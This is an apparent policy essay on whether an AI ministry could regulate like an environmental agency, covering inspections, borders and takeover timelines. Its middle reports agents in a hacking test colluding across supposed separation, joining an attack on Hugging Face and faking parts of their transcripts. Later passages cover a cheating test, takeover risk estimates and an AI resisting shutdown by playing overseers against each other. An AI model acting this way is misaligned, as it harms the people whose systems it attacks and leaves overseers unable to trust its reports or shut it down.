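Rulemaking isn't always slow, either. The Cato Institute found that the agency running Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, typically needs just over a year to make a rule. The workplace safety agency, which expects fierce opposition from industry, took an average of ten years. An AI ministry could expect similar opposition, so a short legal deadline might help, though the EPA has missed many such deadlines.

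### A few developers instead of millions of sources

The United States has more than 280 million registered motor vehicles, as well as factories, farms and power stations. The EPA's roughly 8,300 inspections a year reach only a tiny fraction of them. Reports of Gray Swan's cheating test, by contrast, name seven developers. An AI regulator that made as many inspections as the EPA could visit each of these developers about three times a day.

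Because AI has few developers, a regulator can also act before a product spreads. The EPA reduced lead from millions of exhaust pipes by limiting how much refineries could add to petrol. Testing a model before release is similar, since one check can protect everyone who later uses it.

An inspection is useful only if the inspectors can see what they need. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and how 700 of them joined the attack.

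The investigation was impressively fast. Three outsiders worked at OpenAI for six days, and METR published their report about six weeks after the period they studied. An inspection can evidently keep up with AI even if rulemaking can't. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says OpenAI removed nothing important from the report except where noted.

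OpenAI nonetheless decided what the investigators could examine. It chose the dates and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It first allowed the team two days on its premises, then invited them back twice and provided more complete data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a public inspector should not have to depend on a company's invitation for access.

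If a paper mill refuses to let pollution inspectors in, they can still sample the river downstream. An AI company's internal systems, by contrast, may leave no trace outside the company until something goes wrong. Even the company's records may be unreliable, because METR found that agents had worked out ways to fake parts of their own transcripts.

Each developer also matters more to a government than one polluter usually does. Closing one of 5,000 dry cleaners barely affects the economy, and the ministry can still learn from the other 4,999 what a well-run business looks like. Closing one of seven AI developers would affect millions of customers and perhaps the armed forces. Ministers may also need the company's engineers to explain what went wrong. Britain already relies on OpenAI and Anthropic to support its new biosecurity laboratory.

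A small number of developers build the models, but thousands of hospitals, banks and schools decide how to use them. The mistakes these users make are more like ordinary pollution because they come from many small sources. Existing inspectors of hospitals and banks are better placed to find those mistakes than a new ministry that knows only the developers.

### Borders

Pollution crosses borders, but its sources mostly stay in one place. Sulphur from British and German power stations acidified lakes in Scandinavia in the 1960s and 1970s. Sweden could not inspect those power stations, but Britain and Germany could. Governments signed a treaty on the problem in 1979.

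Factories can move, though slowly. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010), which covers more than three decades, estimated that the Clean Air Act caused the American multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. That shift matters, but it is much too small to cancel the benefits of cleaner air at home.

A model can be copied elsewhere in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries 10^10 bits per second could copy it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Often nobody needs to copy it, because a customer in Tirana can use a model running on computers in Texas.

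A country without its own AI developers still has some influence through its market. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in spring 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after making changes. This works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and a ministry can't recall every copy. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

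Models can also cross borders through theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano thinks they had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a government slows its own developers while their security is this weak, a rival could steal their methods and continue the work.

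Data centres are easier to control because they are large, use a lot of electricity and take years to build. But most companies that train the leading models are American or Chinese, whereas nearly all of the 164 countries with environment ministries had polluters of their own to inspect. An AI ministry in Albania or Kazakhstan has authority over local users and data centres, but it would need foreign help to see how OpenAI trains a model.

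### Two views of the time available

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to be the main influence on how fast AI transforms society. For example, even if AI discovers a new drug in an afternoon, the drug still has to go through clinical trials. They want institutions to reform, perhaps by making trials faster, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that AI's spread in high-stakes fields lags decades behind its invention.

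Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover means that AI systems disempower humanity. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down.

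These figures are personal judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Christiano admits that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their algorithms for now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. His advice would slow OpenAI down, which makes it harder to dismiss as marketing.

The disagreement depends partly on where the danger arises. Slow adoption by hospitals protects patients from a bad diagnostic system, but it doesn't protect anyone if a company loses control of a model in its own data centre. Christiano's short timetable depends on AI rapidly improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their first tests. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle whether AI can rapidly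 improve AI, because a proof is much easier to check than the value of an open-ended research project.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a new ministry has time to get through its first two or three years of disruption. But their view only modestly supports creating one, because much of the reform they want would take place in bodies that already approve drugs, run courts or inspect hospitals. A separate AI ministry could help those bodies share expertise, or it could take away staff they need.

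Christiano's view makes the delay much more serious. A department that opened in January 2027 would settle in January 2029 at the earliest and show benefits from about January 2030. His three years end in November 2029. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of a takeover is 10% in each of the three years:

- Risk over three years: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%
- Risk in the first two years: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

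About 70% of the risk (19 ÷ 27) would fall before the department had settled. It might still be worth building for later years, but anyone who accepts these numbers should first give stronger powers to bodies that already have staff. A pause could give more time, but Christiano thinks fixing the companies' security might take six to 12 months, which is less than a new department needs.

His lectures also suggest a reason to avoid overlapping mandates. Christiano warns that an AI system resisting a shutdown could create confusion and play people with conflicting goals against one another, Gibbs reports. If two ministries each thought they had the authority to order the shutdown, or each thought the other did, some of that confusion would already exist. A government could quickly decide who has that authority without creating a ministry, and then rehearse the shutdown decision with the companies.
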